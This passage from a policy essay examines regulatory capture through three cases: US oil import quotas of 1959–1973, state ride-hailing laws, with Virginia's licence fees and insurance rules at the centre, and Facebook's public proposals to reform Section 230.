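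Cicchetti and Gillen calculated that consumers across the country were paying about $7.4 billion a year more for oil than they would have at world prices. They did the research at the request of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, partly with money from an environmental group. East of the Rockies, the average price in 1970 was $3.93 a barrel, against about $2.50 for foreign oil, and people used 12.8 million barrels a day. Multiplying the gap of $1.43 by a year's consumption gives $6.7 billion. In the west, the gap was $1.01 and the total $720 million.

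Not all of this became profit, because producers spent some of it pumping expensive oil that imports could have replaced. In the west, an estimated 550,000 barrels a day cost more to produce than foreign oil cost to buy. The extra cost ran from nothing on the cheapest of these barrels to $1.12 on the most expensive, averaging 56 cents, for a waste of $112 million a year. Customers were assumed to lose the same amount again by using less oil than they would have at a lower price. The same method applied to the whole country gave a waste of $3.5 billion a year.

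The $7.4 billion figure probably overstates the effect of the quotas. Cicchetti and Gillen acknowledge that part of the price gap came from state production limits and from a law that forced companies to use expensive American tankers between American ports. They also counted about 1.5 million barrels a day of imported residual fuel oil, a heavy fuel for power stations and factories. By 1970 the government barely restricted these imports on the East Coast, and Mitchell (1981), in *Protection for Petroleum Refiners?*, says that foreign prices plus shipping costs determined the fuel's price there. Leaving it out lowers the estimate by about $0.8 billion. The calculation also assumes that the world price would have stayed the same if Americans had bought far more foreign oil. With these corrections, the estimate comes closer to Stigler's.

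### The national-security case and the tariff

Supporters of the quotas argued that a country that relied on foreign oil could lose its supply in a war or a political crisis. *1969 US Petroleum Imports* (1969), a report in the Department of Energy's files, argued for a limit on imports that would encourage every part of the domestic industry to expand as demand grew. Stigler joked that the defence argument would get a big laugh at the Petroleum Club, and said that a tariff would be more economical if defence was the goal.

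A tariff of $1.25 a barrel protects domestic producers and raises pump prices as much as a quota that keeps the American price $1.25 above the world price. But under the tariff the Treasury collects the $1.25 on each imported barrel, while under the quota the refiner holding the import ticket keeps it.

Most of the Task Force's members, including the Secretaries of State and Defense, recommended a tariff. Bergsten thought their plan protected national security adequately. It also addressed the best objection to a tariff, that companies can keep importing as long as they pay, because it would have set a separate ceiling on oil from the Eastern Hemisphere.

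The Secretaries of the Interior and Commerce and the chairman of the Federal Power Commission disagreed. In their *Minority Report*, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published, they said a tariff aimed at a particular domestic price amounted to price-fixing. They warned that if the price fell to $2.50, the country would be "at the mercy of distant supplying countries within ten years". They wanted to keep quotas and let imports rise gradually.

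Arab countries stopped selling oil to the United States in October 1973, six months after the quotas ended, so the danger of a supply cutoff was real. But a quota was a poor way to prepare for one, because it encouraged companies to use up American oil first. Cicchetti and Gillen calculated that storing a full year's worth of imports would cost less than $2 billion a year by 1975, well below their estimate of the waste.

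Some of the rules made little sense as defence policy. Oil that came overland from Canada or Mexico was at first exempt because enemy submarines could not attack it on the way. Mexico had no pipeline to the American market, so companies shipped its oil by tanker to Brownsville, Texas, and trucked it across the border into Mexico and back so that it counted as an overland import. Other tankers then took it to the East Coast. This went on until January 1971. In 1970 Nixon also put a fixed limit on Canadian oil, although Canada was among the United States' safest suppliers.

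### How the quotas ended

In February 1970 Nixon declined to adopt the tariff. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for International Economic Affairs (Flanigan)* recommended a presidential statement that set up a new committee and called for further review. Nixon kept the quotas but repeatedly raised the limits because American production could no longer keep up with demand.

At the same time, foreign oil was getting more expensive. In July 1972 an import ticket was worth $1.00 to $1.20 a barrel. By the following spring, oil from the Persian Gulf cost about $5.30 delivered, against an average of $4.24 for American oil in June. Import rights had become worthless, and in April 1973 Nixon replaced the quotas with a system of licence fees. Bohi and Russell think consumers had put up with the programme because they never noticed that oil prices were failing to fall, but keeping it would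 have meant price rises that everybody could see.

### Small refiners in the 1970s

Small refiners could import 19.5% of their first 10,000 barrels a day in 1969 and 21.7% by 1973. Refineries needed to be much larger than 10,000 barrels a day to run efficiently, and their quota advantage helped small ones survive. Metzger, in a Federal Trade Commission staff report from the late 1980s, attributes the special treatment partly to effective lobbying by the small refiners.

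Small refiners kept their advantage after the quotas ended. From 1971 the government controlled the price of American oil, and after 1973, oil from existing wells sold for about half as much as imported or newly found oil. Refineries with plenty of this cheap oil could undercut the others. According to a policy paper in the Ford Library, officials created the entitlements programme to even out the difference, in effect by making refiners with a lot of cheap oil pay those with little. Small refiners again received an extra subsidy, which made it worthwhile to open small plants that could not otherwise have competed. A refiner's advantage now depended on controls that kept American prices below the world level, whereas under the quotas it had depended on foreign oil staying cheap.

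President Reagan ended the controls in early 1981. American refineries were running at 77% of capacity in January and 67% by mid-July. Metzger links the closures that followed to the loss of the subsidies. Mitchell reports that some small refiners were soon lobbying for a new scheme that would give them a share of other companies' oil whenever supplies ran short.

### The four questions

The evidence of who asked for the exceptions is good, since companies such as Hess are on record, but it is weaker for the original quotas. Economists can show that domestic producers gained and that the government acted after its voluntary scheme had failed to protect them. The claim that producers asked for the quotas is still mostly an inference from who benefited.

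The chemical companies campaigned for import rights and got them. White House papers show that aides were worried about the politics of Nixon's 1970 decision. Bergsten wrote that Flanigan had at first wanted to hand this "politically impossible decision" to Congress, and then planned for a new programme that would last past November 1972, when the next presidential election was due. Philip Areeda, who ran the Task Force's staff, warned in his *Notes on a Meeting of the Cabinet Task Force* (1969) that people would see inaction as surrender to special interests. He also mentioned reports of private meetings with a major oil executive. These papers don't connect Nixon's choice to a particular request.

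The quotas kept out foreign oil, which was the most important competition. They did less to keep out new American companies. Anyone with land could still drill, and there were at least 10,000 producers. Refining was harder to enter. Federal Trade Commission staff say that only existing refineries received import rights, so a newcomer had to buy its oil at the American price. In Puerto Rico, a new refinery could not compete without a special deal like the one Phillips had, so the government decided who could enter.

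The evidence is strongest that the quotas left the public worse off. Estimates using different methods put the cost to consumers at several billion dollars a year, and either a tariff or a stockpile would have provided the same security for less. This is close to what Carpenter and Moss call strong capture, but their test also requires proof of intent and influence, which is incomplete for the 1959 decision.

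## Ride-hailing laws: statutes, licence fees and agency reports

The oil quotas gave import rights to companies that were already refining oil. Many American cities did something similar for taxi owners. They capped the number of cabs and issued a transferable permit, called a medallion, for each one. A newcomer had to buy or lease a medallion from an existing owner.

New York introduced its cap on taxis in 1937. Unemployed men had turned to driving during the Depression, and there were too many cabs for anyone to earn a decent living, so the cap had a public purpose as well as a private one. But the city kept it long after the Depression ended, and the number of medallions, or taxi permits, stayed at 11,787 from the late 1940s until 1996. By 2014 some were selling for more than $1 million. A buyer who wanted a 5% return on that price had to expect about $50,000 a year from the permit alone.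 The New York Times reported in 2019 that reckless lending had inflated the price, so the price overstates what the cap was worth. Within a few years of Uber's arrival some medallions sold for less than $200,000, and many drivers who had borrowed to buy one were ruined.

Virginia protected its taxi companies less visibly. According to the Virginia Department of Motor Vehicles' *Transportation Network Companies in Virginia* (2014), a limousine firm had to charge for at least an hour, even if the trip took ten minutes, and could not carry another group during that hour. That made limousines impractical for short trips. A company that wanted to carry the general public anywhere within an area had to show that the service was needed there. Officials wrote in the department's follow-up report, *Transportation Network Companies* (2016), that a lawyer for taxi companies often protested against such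 applications, arguing that there was no need. They thought the state's many licence categories largely served to divide up the market and protect the firms in each part of it. When the department suggested merging the categories in 2014, taxi and limousine companies mostly opposed the idea.

### From illegal to licensed

Uber at first used only licensed chauffeurs. In 2012 two other San Francisco companies, Sidecar and Lyft, launched services in which ordinary people drove their own cars, and Uber copied them in February 2013. California's regulators wrote statewide rules for these services later that year and coined the term "transportation network company".

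By autumn 2013 Virginia officials had evidence that Uber and Lyft drivers were working in the Washington suburbs. The department ordered the companies to stop. In the summer of 2014 they applied for temporary permission under a law meant for services that the public urgently needs and existing carriers cannot provide. The department consulted the governor's office and the attorney general, and granted the permission from 6 August. The conditions were easy to meet. Freed (2014) pointed out in *Relax Virginia Uber and Lyft Are Now Completely Legal* that both companies had long said they checked drivers' backgrounds and carried $1 million of liability insurance during rides.

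Starting service before they had permission probably helped Uber and Lyft in Virginia, because by the time the legislature met in January 2015, a ban would have taken away something people were using. Tom Rust, who sponsored the bill that became law, called it a service that "Virginians clearly like to use", according to Virginia Business' *Legislation would create permanent law for how Uber, Lyft can operate* (2015). The same approach went less smoothly in Maryland, where regulators ruled in August 2014 that Uber needed a permit, and six months later it was still operating without one.

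Taxi drivers had reason to worry about legalisation. Jon Liss, who lobbied for drivers in Arlington and Alexandria, predicted that many of Virginia's 5,400 taxi owners would give up. The number of registered taxis fell slowly at first, by 7.5% between November 2014 and July 2016, from 5,233 to 4,840.

### Who proposed the licence fee

The 2015 law charged a ride-hailing company $100,000 for its first certificate and $60,000 for each annual renewal. A new limousine or shuttle firm paid a $50 filing fee and $3 a year for each vehicle.

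The higher fee started with the department's 2014 study, not with a request from Uber and Lyft. The study proposed $70,000 for the first licence, $3,000 for a renewal and $50 a year for every car. Officials wanted to cover their costs, which they put at about $632,000 in the first year and $310,000 a year after that, mostly for three new enforcement officers. They assumed that five companies would apply and that drivers would register 5,900 cars, which was 500 more than the number of taxis in the state. On those assumptions, the fees would bring in $645,000 in the first year and exactly $310,000 in each later year.

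Lyft's public policy manager objected in November 2014 that the department had not fully discussed such a "substantial cost requirement" with the companies, and asked how it compared with the fees for traditional carriers. The Virginia Limousine Association objected more strongly, because its members also wanted to use apps. It predicted that more than 400 Virginia firms would eventually close "in favor of two California based businesses". Jonathan Trainum, president of Napoleon Taxi in Richmond, asked where the estimate of five companies had come from, since only Uber and Lyft were showing any interest.

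The legislature changed these fees. LegiScan's *VA HB1981* (2015) records a House bill that had the department's fees of $70,000 and $3,000 and died in committee. In January a Senate subcommittee advanced a version with a $100,000 licence, according to UrbanTurf's *Legislation Could Make Uber and Lyft Legal in Virginia*. The House passed its own bill with the lower fees at the end of the month. The law that Governor Terry McAuliffe signed in February had the higher fees and dropped the $50 charge for each car.

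The loss of that charge mattered more than the extra $30,000. Here is what the two versions would cost a company for each driver, if every driver has one car:

| Drivers | 2014 proposal, first year | 2015 law, first year | 2014 proposal, later years | 2015 law, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $750 | $1,000 | $80 | $600 |
| 5,000 | $64 | $20 | $51 | $12 |
| 50,000 | $51 | $2 | $50 | $1.20 |

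The legislature raised the cost of later years more than sevenfold for the smallest company in the table and cut it to about a fortieth for the largest. The department had also badly underestimated the number of cars. Drivers had registered 144,461 by September 2016. At $50 each, the fees on those cars would have come to $7.2 million a year, although some occasional drivers would surely not have registered if it had cost them anything.

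Randy Allen of the limousine association told the trade magazine Chauffeur Driven that the Senate committee had dropped the charge for each car because Uber and Lyft, worried about drivers who could not afford it, asked it to. Allen's members competed with Uber and Lyft, and nobody else seems to have confirmed his account. It is plausible, though, because the companies depended on people who drove a few hours a week and might not pay $50 to start. They could have wanted the charge removed for that reason alone, without considering smaller competitors.

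*New regulations for Uber and Lyft open the door for expansion* (Lazo, 2015) reported that both companies later praised the new rules in Virginia and Washington as good compromises. This shows they could accept the fee as part of a package that made them legal, but not that they asked for it.

Lehrer, Norquist and Feinberg (2015), who led three free-market groups, might have been expected to object to the $100,000, but they did not mention it when they wrote to legislators the day after the Senate committee approved its bill. They praised the bill and warned against "steep barriers to entry", by which they meant the insurance and background checks in a rival bill.

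### What the fee did

Only two companies, Uber and Lyft, applied in the first year. The department collected about $610,000 from all its ride-hailing fees and spent $1.27 million, so the fees did not even cover its costs.

Sidecar had taken part in the department's study and shown some interest in Virginia, but it later decided that it could not afford to compete there, citing the $100,000 fee. Several other companies asked the department about expanding into the state, but none applied. Some of Uber's and Lyft's competitors elsewhere offered services that the two did not, such as rides for children, so Virginians may have missed out on such services as well as lower prices.

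This is unusually good evidence that a rule kept rivals out, because it comes from the agency that collected the fees and had to admit that its plan had gone wrong. But a cheaper licence would not have saved Sidecar, which was struggling everywhere against better-funded competitors and stopped carrying passengers at the end of 2015. The department was guessing about the other companies when it called the fees "probably a deterrent".

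The arithmetic supports the guess, since a flat fee of $100,000 came to $1,000 per driver for a company with 100 drivers and $20 per driver for one with 5,000. Salop and Scheffman analysed a different case, in which a rule adds to the cost of every unit a small firm sells. A flat fee does not make the next ride more expensive, but a company has to pay it before the first ride, which is worse for a company that does not know whether it will find any customers.

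The department proposed letting each company choose between paying the flat fee and paying an extra $20 each time it bought a driver's record for a background check. Under the second option, a company with 100 drivers would pay $2,000 in total to get started. A company with 5,000 drivers would pay $100,000 under either option in its first year and would do better with the flat $60,000 fee at renewal. The legislature agreed, and the change took effect in July 2017, according to Plural Policy's *HB 2032* (2017). Both options are still in the Code of Virginia's *Filing and application fees*, which also entitles a company that chose the flat fee to a $90,000 refund if the department rejects its application.

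Virginia removed most of the barrier within about two years, at the request of the agency that had first suggested a large fee. The new scheme still favours the biggest companies, since one with 50,000 drivers can renew for about a dollar per driver, but it no longer stops small companies from trying to enter the market.

### The reservation app

Another part of Virginia's law kept out UZURV, a Richmond start-up that let passengers book a particular driver in advance. The driver was then supposed to complete the trip through Uber's or Lyft's app, but the law barred drivers from arranging rides except through the app of a licensed ride-hailing company.

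The legislature added that restriction after Uber, Lyft and others raised concerns about drivers taking passengers privately. The restriction made sense because neither the company's insurance nor the driver's own would cover such a trip. But it also meant that nobody could build a business on top of the two networks without Uber's and Lyft's involvement. UZURV applied for a licence as a transport broker, and the department refused because brokers could only hire licensed carriers. At the end of November 2016 the department announced that from January it would cite drivers who used UZURV. Uber or Lyft would then have to suspend those drivers for at least a year.

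In the preceding months, both companies had started offering their own advance reservations in parts of Virginia. The department noted that this gave customers an alternative to UZURV. It also suggested that legislators could let UZURV operate temporarily while they studied the question, which implies that officials saw little danger to the public.

### The million-dollar insurance rule

Ordinary car insurance does not cover driving for money. On New Year's Eve 2013, a driver who was logged in to Uber but had no passenger killed a six-year-old girl in San Francisco, and the company denied responsibility. Legislators clearly had to act on insurance, and to decide how much to require and when.

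Most states settled on similar insurance terms. While drivers are waiting for a request, they need cover of $50,000 for each injured person, $100,000 for each accident and $25,000 for property. Once they accept a ride, the minimum rises to $1 million. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body for state insurance regulators, released a "compromise model bill" with these figures in March 2015, and an organisation of state legislators adopted the same insurance requirements that July. *Rethinking TNC Regulations*, testimony to Virginia legislators from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, attributes the bill to Uber, Lyft and a number of insurers. Virginia's motor vehicle officials say regulators also took part. Virginia passed its own law, with nearly the same amounts, a month before the model appeared.

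The Mercatus testimony treats the $1 million insurance minimum as a barrier to entry. It was higher than many states required of taxis and limousines, and in Virginia a small airport shuttle needed only $350,000. Uber and Lyft already carried $1 million, so the rule changed nothing for them, while a new app would have to buy the same cover before it had much revenue. According to the testimony, companies sometimes lobby to make their own practices compulsory for this reason, but it cites no evidence that Uber or Lyft did so here. Both companies badly needed legislators to accept that their cars were safe, and the cheapest way to persuade them was to guarantee the cover they already carried.

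In its letter to the Virginia department, Lyft opposed compulsory primary cover for the waiting period, saying that it could raise insurance costs by up to 500% and would discourage new companies, "because only the most well-funded companies" could bear it. A firm trying to shut out rivals would be unlikely to make that complaint, but Lyft was much smaller than Uber and may have been thinking of itself. Lyft also opposed a requirement in the department's draft for an extra $200,000 of cover whenever a driver was logged in. The waiting-period rule survived, but the extra cover is missing from the department's later list of what the law required.

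The limousine association wanted every ride-hailing driver to have commercial insurance around the clock, as its members did, often at more than 10% of their revenue. The rival House bill that the free-market groups opposed would have required $1 million of cover at all times. A full-time limousine firm can spread that expense over a full week of work, but a student who drives on Friday nights can't, and the department thought such a rule would have reduced the supply of drivers. Each side could sincerely say that its own version protected passengers, but round-the-clock cover favours the older taxi and limousine firms over companies with many part-time drivers, which benefit from cover that starts only when the driver accepts a ride.

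Legislators have since reduced one part of the package. Virginia had also required $1 million of uninsured-motorist cover, which pays people in the car when another driver is at fault and has no insurance. A 2023 law cut this to the ordinary minimum for all cars, $30,000 for each injured person and $60,000 for each accident, according to the summary of the House version in VPAP's *HB1495* (2023). California cut its requirement in 2025 from $1 million to $60,000 a person and $300,000 an accident. Uber had campaigned for the California change, arguing that insurance was pushing up fares. A company that valued expensive insurance mainly as a barrier to competitors would not have done that. The $1 million of liability cover remained in place.

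### Licence fees in other states

Virginia's fee was unusually high. The department found in 2016 that most states charged between $1,000 and $15,000 a year, and many charged nothing. Its officials wrote that only Colorado's fee was as high as Virginia's. According to the Mercatus testimony, fees ranged from $250 in Kentucky to $300,000 in Georgia.

Georgia's 2015 law based its licence fee on fleet size. Companies with the largest fleets paid $300,000, while a start-up with a small fleet paid far less. Colorado's 2014 law set a flat annual fee of $111,250. A company that renewed every year paid more in Colorado than in Virginia, whatever its size.

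The variety in states' licence fees is evidence against a coordinated plan. If Uber and Lyft had wanted high fees to keep out newcomers, and had the influence to get them, more states would have charged them. Their influence is easier to see in the insurance terms, which barely vary, and in which level of government makes the rules.

### Overriding the cities

Taxi regulation in the United States is mostly local. When states legalised ride-hailing, many took control of it away from local government. Virginia's draft law put the companies under the "exclusive control, supervision and regulation" of the state department and gave cities no power to add rules. Taxis remained under local rules. Trainum, the taxi owner, complained that cities would have to help enforce a law without being able to charge for it.

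The National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group that opposed these laws, counted 41 states that had overridden local ride-hailing rules in some way by 2017. The count combines states that took over regulation completely with those that left cities some powers, so it is a fair indication of how common preemption became but not of how much power any one city lost.

There is a reasonable argument for regulating ride-hailing by state rather than by city. A single trip can cross several city boundaries, and a new company can follow one set of rules much more easily than fifty, so state preemption of city rules makes it easier to enter the market. It also lets a few well-funded companies concentrate their lobbying in one place. AI companies now make the same argument for having federal law override state laws.

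Austin, Texas, had the most open fight, which was over fingerprints. Ride-hailing companies check drivers by name and social security number through private contractors, while many cities fingerprint taxi drivers and compare the prints with police records. Virginia had already had a quieter version of this argument. The department's first draft required fingerprints from any driver whom the company had not met in person. Lyft replied that police records were often incomplete, and Uber objected too. John Massoud, of a taxi company in Arlington, wrote that many of his former drivers had two or three social security numbers, so a check by name would miss things. The department dropped the requirement in November 2014, explaining that federal law did not let the police give the results to a private company. The companies got what they wanted, but perhaps not because of their objections.

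Austin's council voted in December 2015 to require fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers. Uber and Lyft paid for a petition that forced a referendum, then spent more than $8 million on the campaign, an unusually large sum for a city vote. In May 2016, 56% of voters sided with the council. Both companies switched off their apps in the city two days later.

Uber and Lyft's departure from Austin created the nearest thing to an experiment on entry in this industry. Within months, about six smaller services, including the local non-profit RideAustin, were operating there under the rules that Uber and Lyft had called unworkable. Fingerprinting had not kept small companies out, and because the two big ones had chosen to leave, it had in effect sheltered the newcomers from competition with them.

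In May 2017 the Texas legislature passed a law that cancelled the local rules. It required companies to hold a state permit, which cost $5,000 a year, and to run background checks, but it did not require fingerprints. Uber and Lyft came back to Austin as soon as the governor signed it. Fare, one of the new companies, closed its Austin service within weeks. Fasten, another, left in 2018, and RideAustin shut down in 2020.

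Austin's smaller companies lost their customers to bigger networks with more drivers and shorter waits. This was ordinary competition. The state law did not shut them out, since its fee was modest and it applied to every company. Austin is therefore a case of firms getting a rule weakened, not of firms using one to keep out rivals. Whether the public lost depends on how much fingerprinting improves safety, which the two sides never settled. Austin's voters had voted to keep the fingerprinting requirement, and the state overruled them.

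The same pattern occurred in Minnesota in 2024, when Minneapolis set a minimum pay rate for drivers, Uber and Lyft threatened to leave, and the state replaced the city's rule with a lower statewide minimum. The leaked Uber Files and a French parliamentary inquiry into Uber's dealings with Emmanuel Macron are better sources on how the company lobbied national governments outside the United States.

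### Proposition 22

In California, the dispute was over whether drivers were employees. A 2019 state law made it much harder for companies to treat workers as independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage, overtime or sick pay. The companies responded with Proposition 22, a ballot measure to exempt app-based drivers. The measure had already qualified for the ballot when, in August 2020, a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to comply with the law.

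Uber, Lyft and the delivery companies DoorDash, Instacart and Postmates contributed about $200 million to the campaign for California's Proposition 22, making it the most expensive ballot measure in the state's history at the time. Opponents, mainly trade unions, raised roughly a tenth of that. About 59% of voters approved the measure in November 2020.

The measure gave drivers some benefits in exchange. They receive at least 120% of the local minimum wage for the time between accepting a ride and finishing it, but not for time spent waiting for a request. Those who drive enough hours also get money towards health insurance. The measure overrode local rules on the same subjects, and the legislature can amend it only with a seven-eighths majority, which is close to impossible to get.

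The companies openly sponsored the measure, reported their spending on it, and clearly succeeded in changing the law. It is less certain how much the money mattered. Voters may have liked cheap rides and feared losing them, and the companies had warned that they might have to shut down or raise prices. But the measure left opponents little room to bargain afterwards, and probably few voters considered the seven-eighths clause.

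The exemption did not protect the companies from newcomers, since a new app gets it too. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, it is closer to corrosive capture, if it is capture at all. People who think flexible work is worth more to drivers than employment rights would say the public gained.

A union and several drivers sued. In July 2024 the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the measure on a narrow point. The state constitution gives the legislature power over compensation for injured workers, and the challengers argued that voters could not interfere with that power. The court held that voters could legislate on the subject too. It did not decide whether the law was fair to drivers.

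In 2025, under a deal between the companies and the unions, California gave ride-hailing drivers the right to bargain collectively while remaining contractors, and in the same package it cut the uninsured-motorist requirement. By then, states were mostly arguing about how drivers and passengers should be treated rather than whether to allow the business. In Virginia, according to the Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026), one bill requires confidential annual reports on fares and drivers' earnings and requires companies to tell drivers how they decide whom to remove from the app. The tracking service PolicyRisk lists that bill as law from April 2026. Another bill that passed the legislature would require identity checks on drivers and an option to record rides, according to the department. Rules like these add little to a large company's cost per ride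 but more to a small company's.

### The shared-fleet pledge and robotaxis

In February 2018 Uber, Lyft and 13 other transport companies signed the Shared Mobility Principles for Livable Cities. Most of the ten principles, such as planning streets for people rather than cars, were uncontroversial. The tenth was that self-driving cars in dense urban areas should operate only in shared fleets. Read literally, this would stop people from using their own driverless cars in city centres.

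Critics immediately saw an attempt to ban the competition. A family with its own driverless car would need Uber less, and car makers hoping to sell such cars would lose their best market under a ban. Both Uber and Lyft were developing self-driving technology at the time.

But Robin Chase, a co-founder of the car-sharing company Zipcar, had drawn up the principles in 2017 with a group of environmental and transport organisations, for reasons that had nothing to do with Uber's profits. They argued that shared fleets would give more people affordable access, that professionals would maintain the cars and update the software, and that cities would need fewer vehicles and less parking. This is an unusually clear example of Yandle's story of the bootleggers and the Baptists, since public-interest advocates wrote the text and companies that stood to profit signed it a few months later. The signatures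 are no reason to reject the case for shared fleets, but they do suggest looking hard at the word "only", because a charge on empty or single-passenger cars might reduce traffic just as well without forbidding anyone to own one.

The pledge was not binding and had little effect. Uber and Lyft sold their self-driving divisions in 2020 and 2021. Since 2025, passengers in Austin and Atlanta who order an Uber may get a driverless car from Waymo, Google's sister company.

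State rules for robotaxis have developed differently. California requires one set of permits from its motor vehicle department to run driverless cars and another from its utilities commission to charge passengers for rides. Texas barred its cities from regulating self-driving vehicles in 2017, the same year it overrode Austin's fingerprinting requirement for ride-hailing drivers. In 2025 it passed a law requiring commercial operators of driverless vehicles to get state authorisation. Neither state reserves its city streets for shared fleets.

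## Public calls for regulation by Facebook and the large oil companies

Uber and Lyft mostly lobbied for permission to operate and for lighter rules. By contrast, between 2017 and 2021 Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, repeatedly and publicly backed new rules for internet companies, and some of the largest oil companies asked for federal rules on methane. These statements are public and dated, but the companies' reasons for making them are much harder to establish.

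### FOSTA

In 2017 a Senate investigation found that Backpage, a classified-ads site, had been deleting words such as "teenage" from sex ads and then publishing them. Trafficking victims had sued the site and lost because of Section 230. Congress responded with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which became law in April 2018. The act removed Section 230's protection against some lawsuits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking, and made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution.

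The large internet companies at first opposed the Senate sex trafficking bill. In November 2017 their trade group, the Internet Association, endorsed a revised version. Days earlier, members of Congress had spent two days questioning Facebook, Google and Twitter about Russian interference in the 2016 election. Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, announced her support a week after the association did, according to The Hill's *Facebook backs Senate sex trafficking bill*.

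The usual account is that Facebook broke with the rest of the industry. It comes from a New York Times investigation quoted in Brown's (2018) *Facebook Supported 'Sex Trafficking' Law FOSTA to Cozy Up to Republican Critics*. Two congressional staffers and three technology industry officials told the newspaper that Facebook "broke ranks" in the hope of repairing its relations with both parties. The dates make this look odd, since the trade group, the Internet Association, changed its position before Sandberg did. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform*, which also relies on the Times, suggests that Facebook changed its mind after the hearings and that this prompted the association's reversal. The association never sounded keen, and when the Senate passed FOSTA with only two votes against, it promised in its *Statement On The Senate Passage Of FOSTA* to resist further attempts to weaken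 Section 230.

If the Times's sources were right, Facebook wanted goodwill in Congress more than it wanted the law. But the sources were anonymous, and some may have worked for companies that Facebook had annoyed.

Critics suspected another motive. Techdirt's *Will Sheryl Sandberg And Facebook Help Small Websites Threatened By SESTA?*, published while the bill was in committee, predicted massive problems for small sites. *Section 230 Reform* (Perault, 2021) points out that FOSTA forced smaller dating sites to close and that Facebook entered online dating shortly afterwards. Facebook announced its dating service on 1 May 2018, less than three weeks after Trump signed the law. Perault, a former director of public policy at Facebook, does not claim that the dating plans influenced the company's position, and nobody seems to have produced a document showing that they did.

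### Four ideas for the internet

On 30 March 2019 Zuckerberg published an article in the Washington Post, which Facebook reposted as *Four Ideas to Regulate the Internet* (Zuckerberg, 2019). Two weeks earlier, a gunman had used Facebook to livestream his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating how the company handled people's data and fined it $5 billion that July.

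In his article, Zuckerberg asked for rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and data portability. For harmful content, he suggested that independent bodies set standards and measure companies against them, and that every major internet service publish quarterly figures on what it removed. Facebook already published similar reports. For privacy, he wanted other countries to adopt something like the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which Facebook already had to follow in Europe. He preferred one common framework to laws that varied by country and state. Economists have since measured whether the European law favoured large firms, but Zuckerberg's article doesn't show whether it did.

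Zuckerberg's request for data portability doesn't fit the theory that he wanted to shut out competitors, because letting people take their data to another service would make it easier to leave Facebook. A company interested only in protecting its position would have had little reason to suggest it, unless it expected Congress to ignore the idea.

By November 2020, Mark Zuckerberg was also asking Congress to update Section 230. In his *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg* (2020) to the Senate Judiciary Committee, he supported more transparency and said that changes should not stop people from building new companies. Abril (2020), in *How much reform does Big Tech really want?*, observed that he and Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, were mostly recommending things their companies already did or planned to do. Paul Barrett of New York University told her that the companies were under political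 and public-relations pressure to sound open to regulation.

### The 2021 proposal

Zuckerberg became more specific in March 2021, when he, Dorsey and Google's Sundar Pichai appeared before two House subcommittees. In his written *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg* (2021), he proposed that platforms should keep their protection from liability for certain types of illegal content only if they met "best practices" for dealing with it. A platform would have to show that it had systems for identifying and removing illegal content, but it would not lose its protection just because those systems missed a particular post.

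Suppose a dealer sells counterfeit opioids through a platform and a buyer's family sues the platform. Under Section 230, a judge would normally dismiss the case early. Under Zuckerberg's plan, the platform would first have to show that it had adequate systems for catching drug sales. If it could show this, it would still be protected, even though it had missed this dealer. Otherwise the case would continue, and the family would still have to prove the platform legally responsible.

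A third party, which Zuckerberg did not name, would define what counted as adequate. He wanted its standards to leave out "unrelated issues like encryption or privacy changes". That mattered to Facebook because it was planning to encrypt Messenger and would then be unable to read the messages. For content that was harmful but legal, he asked only for more openness about how companies make and enforce their rules.

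He and his company described the allowance for smaller platforms differently. In his written testimony, he said that the definition of an adequate system "could be proportionate to platform size", which suggests a lighter duty for small firms. He went further in reply to a question about start-ups from Representative John Curtis, saying that he would apply the changes only to larger platforms (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Disinformation Nation*, 2023). He wanted "the next student in a dorm room" to face as little regulation as possible until the student's company could afford such systems. Facebook's fact sheet *The Internet Needs New Rules* also promised exceptions for smaller companies. None of these statements specified the line between large and small.

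### The case against it

The obvious objection was that Facebook already had the systems and most of its competitors did not. Zuckerberg told the committee that more than 35,000 people at Facebook worked on safety and security, three times as many as in 2016. According to Perault, Twitter had roughly 4,500 employees in total and Reddit about 700. Soave (2021) argued in *Perhaps Facebook Supports Section 230 Reform* that the plan could secure Facebook's advantage over Twitter, and that Facebook was also better placed to lobby whoever judged the systems. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the proposal an "explicit plea" for rules that only Facebook and perhaps a few other dominant services could meet, as Nextgov reported in *Democrats and Republicans United in Big Tech Frustration* (2021).

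Techdirt's *Beware Of Facebook CEOs Bearing Section 230 Reform Proposals* conceded that Facebook's plan was more sensible than nearly every bill before Congress. But it argued that Facebook's practices would likely become the definition of best practice, so Facebook would not have to change while everyone else struggled to copy them. Copying might not even work for some sites. Wikipedia's users moderate it themselves, so a standard based on thousands of paid moderators would suit it badly.

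Perault's more technical objection is probably the strongest. Section 230 is valuable to small companies largely because it ends lawsuits before discovery, the expensive stage at which each side must hand over documents. A court can't easily decide whether a company's systems are adequate without looking at those documents. A small platform with adequate systems could therefore win every case and still be bankrupted by legal fees.

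### The replies

The exemption addresses much of this concern. If the rules applied only to large platforms, a start-up would face no new costs, and the proposal would not be a barrier to entry in the ordinary sense. It would still hurt mid-sized companies such as Twitter and Reddit, which were probably too big to be exempt but had far fewer staff than Facebook. For them the proposal looks more like Salop and Scheffman's model, in which a large firm gains from a rule that raises its competitors' costs more than its own.

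Size thresholds also cause problems. Dorsey told the committee that it would be very hard to determine which platforms were large, and that trying "may incentivize the wrong things", according to Quartz's *Jack Dorsey is leaving Mark Zuckerberg to fight Section 230 alone*. Techdirt cited France, where strict labour laws apply from 50 employees and many companies have 49.

Facebook also faced political pressure. Brookings counted more than 25 bills to amend or repeal Section 230 in the Congress that ended in January 2021. Trump had demanded repeal, and Joe Biden had called for it during his 2020 campaign. If Zuckerberg expected Congress to act, he might have offered conditional protection because it was better than none. His support would then show only that he preferred his plan over repeal, not over the existing law.

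Google's behaviour also counts somewhat against the critics' argument. It was under similar pressure and had expensive moderation systems, yet Pichai defended Section 230 in his written testimony for the same hearing. If the plan clearly favoured the largest companies, Google should have wanted it too. Perhaps Google needed goodwill less than Facebook did, or worried more about how Congress would change the proposal in drafting.

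### What became of the proposal

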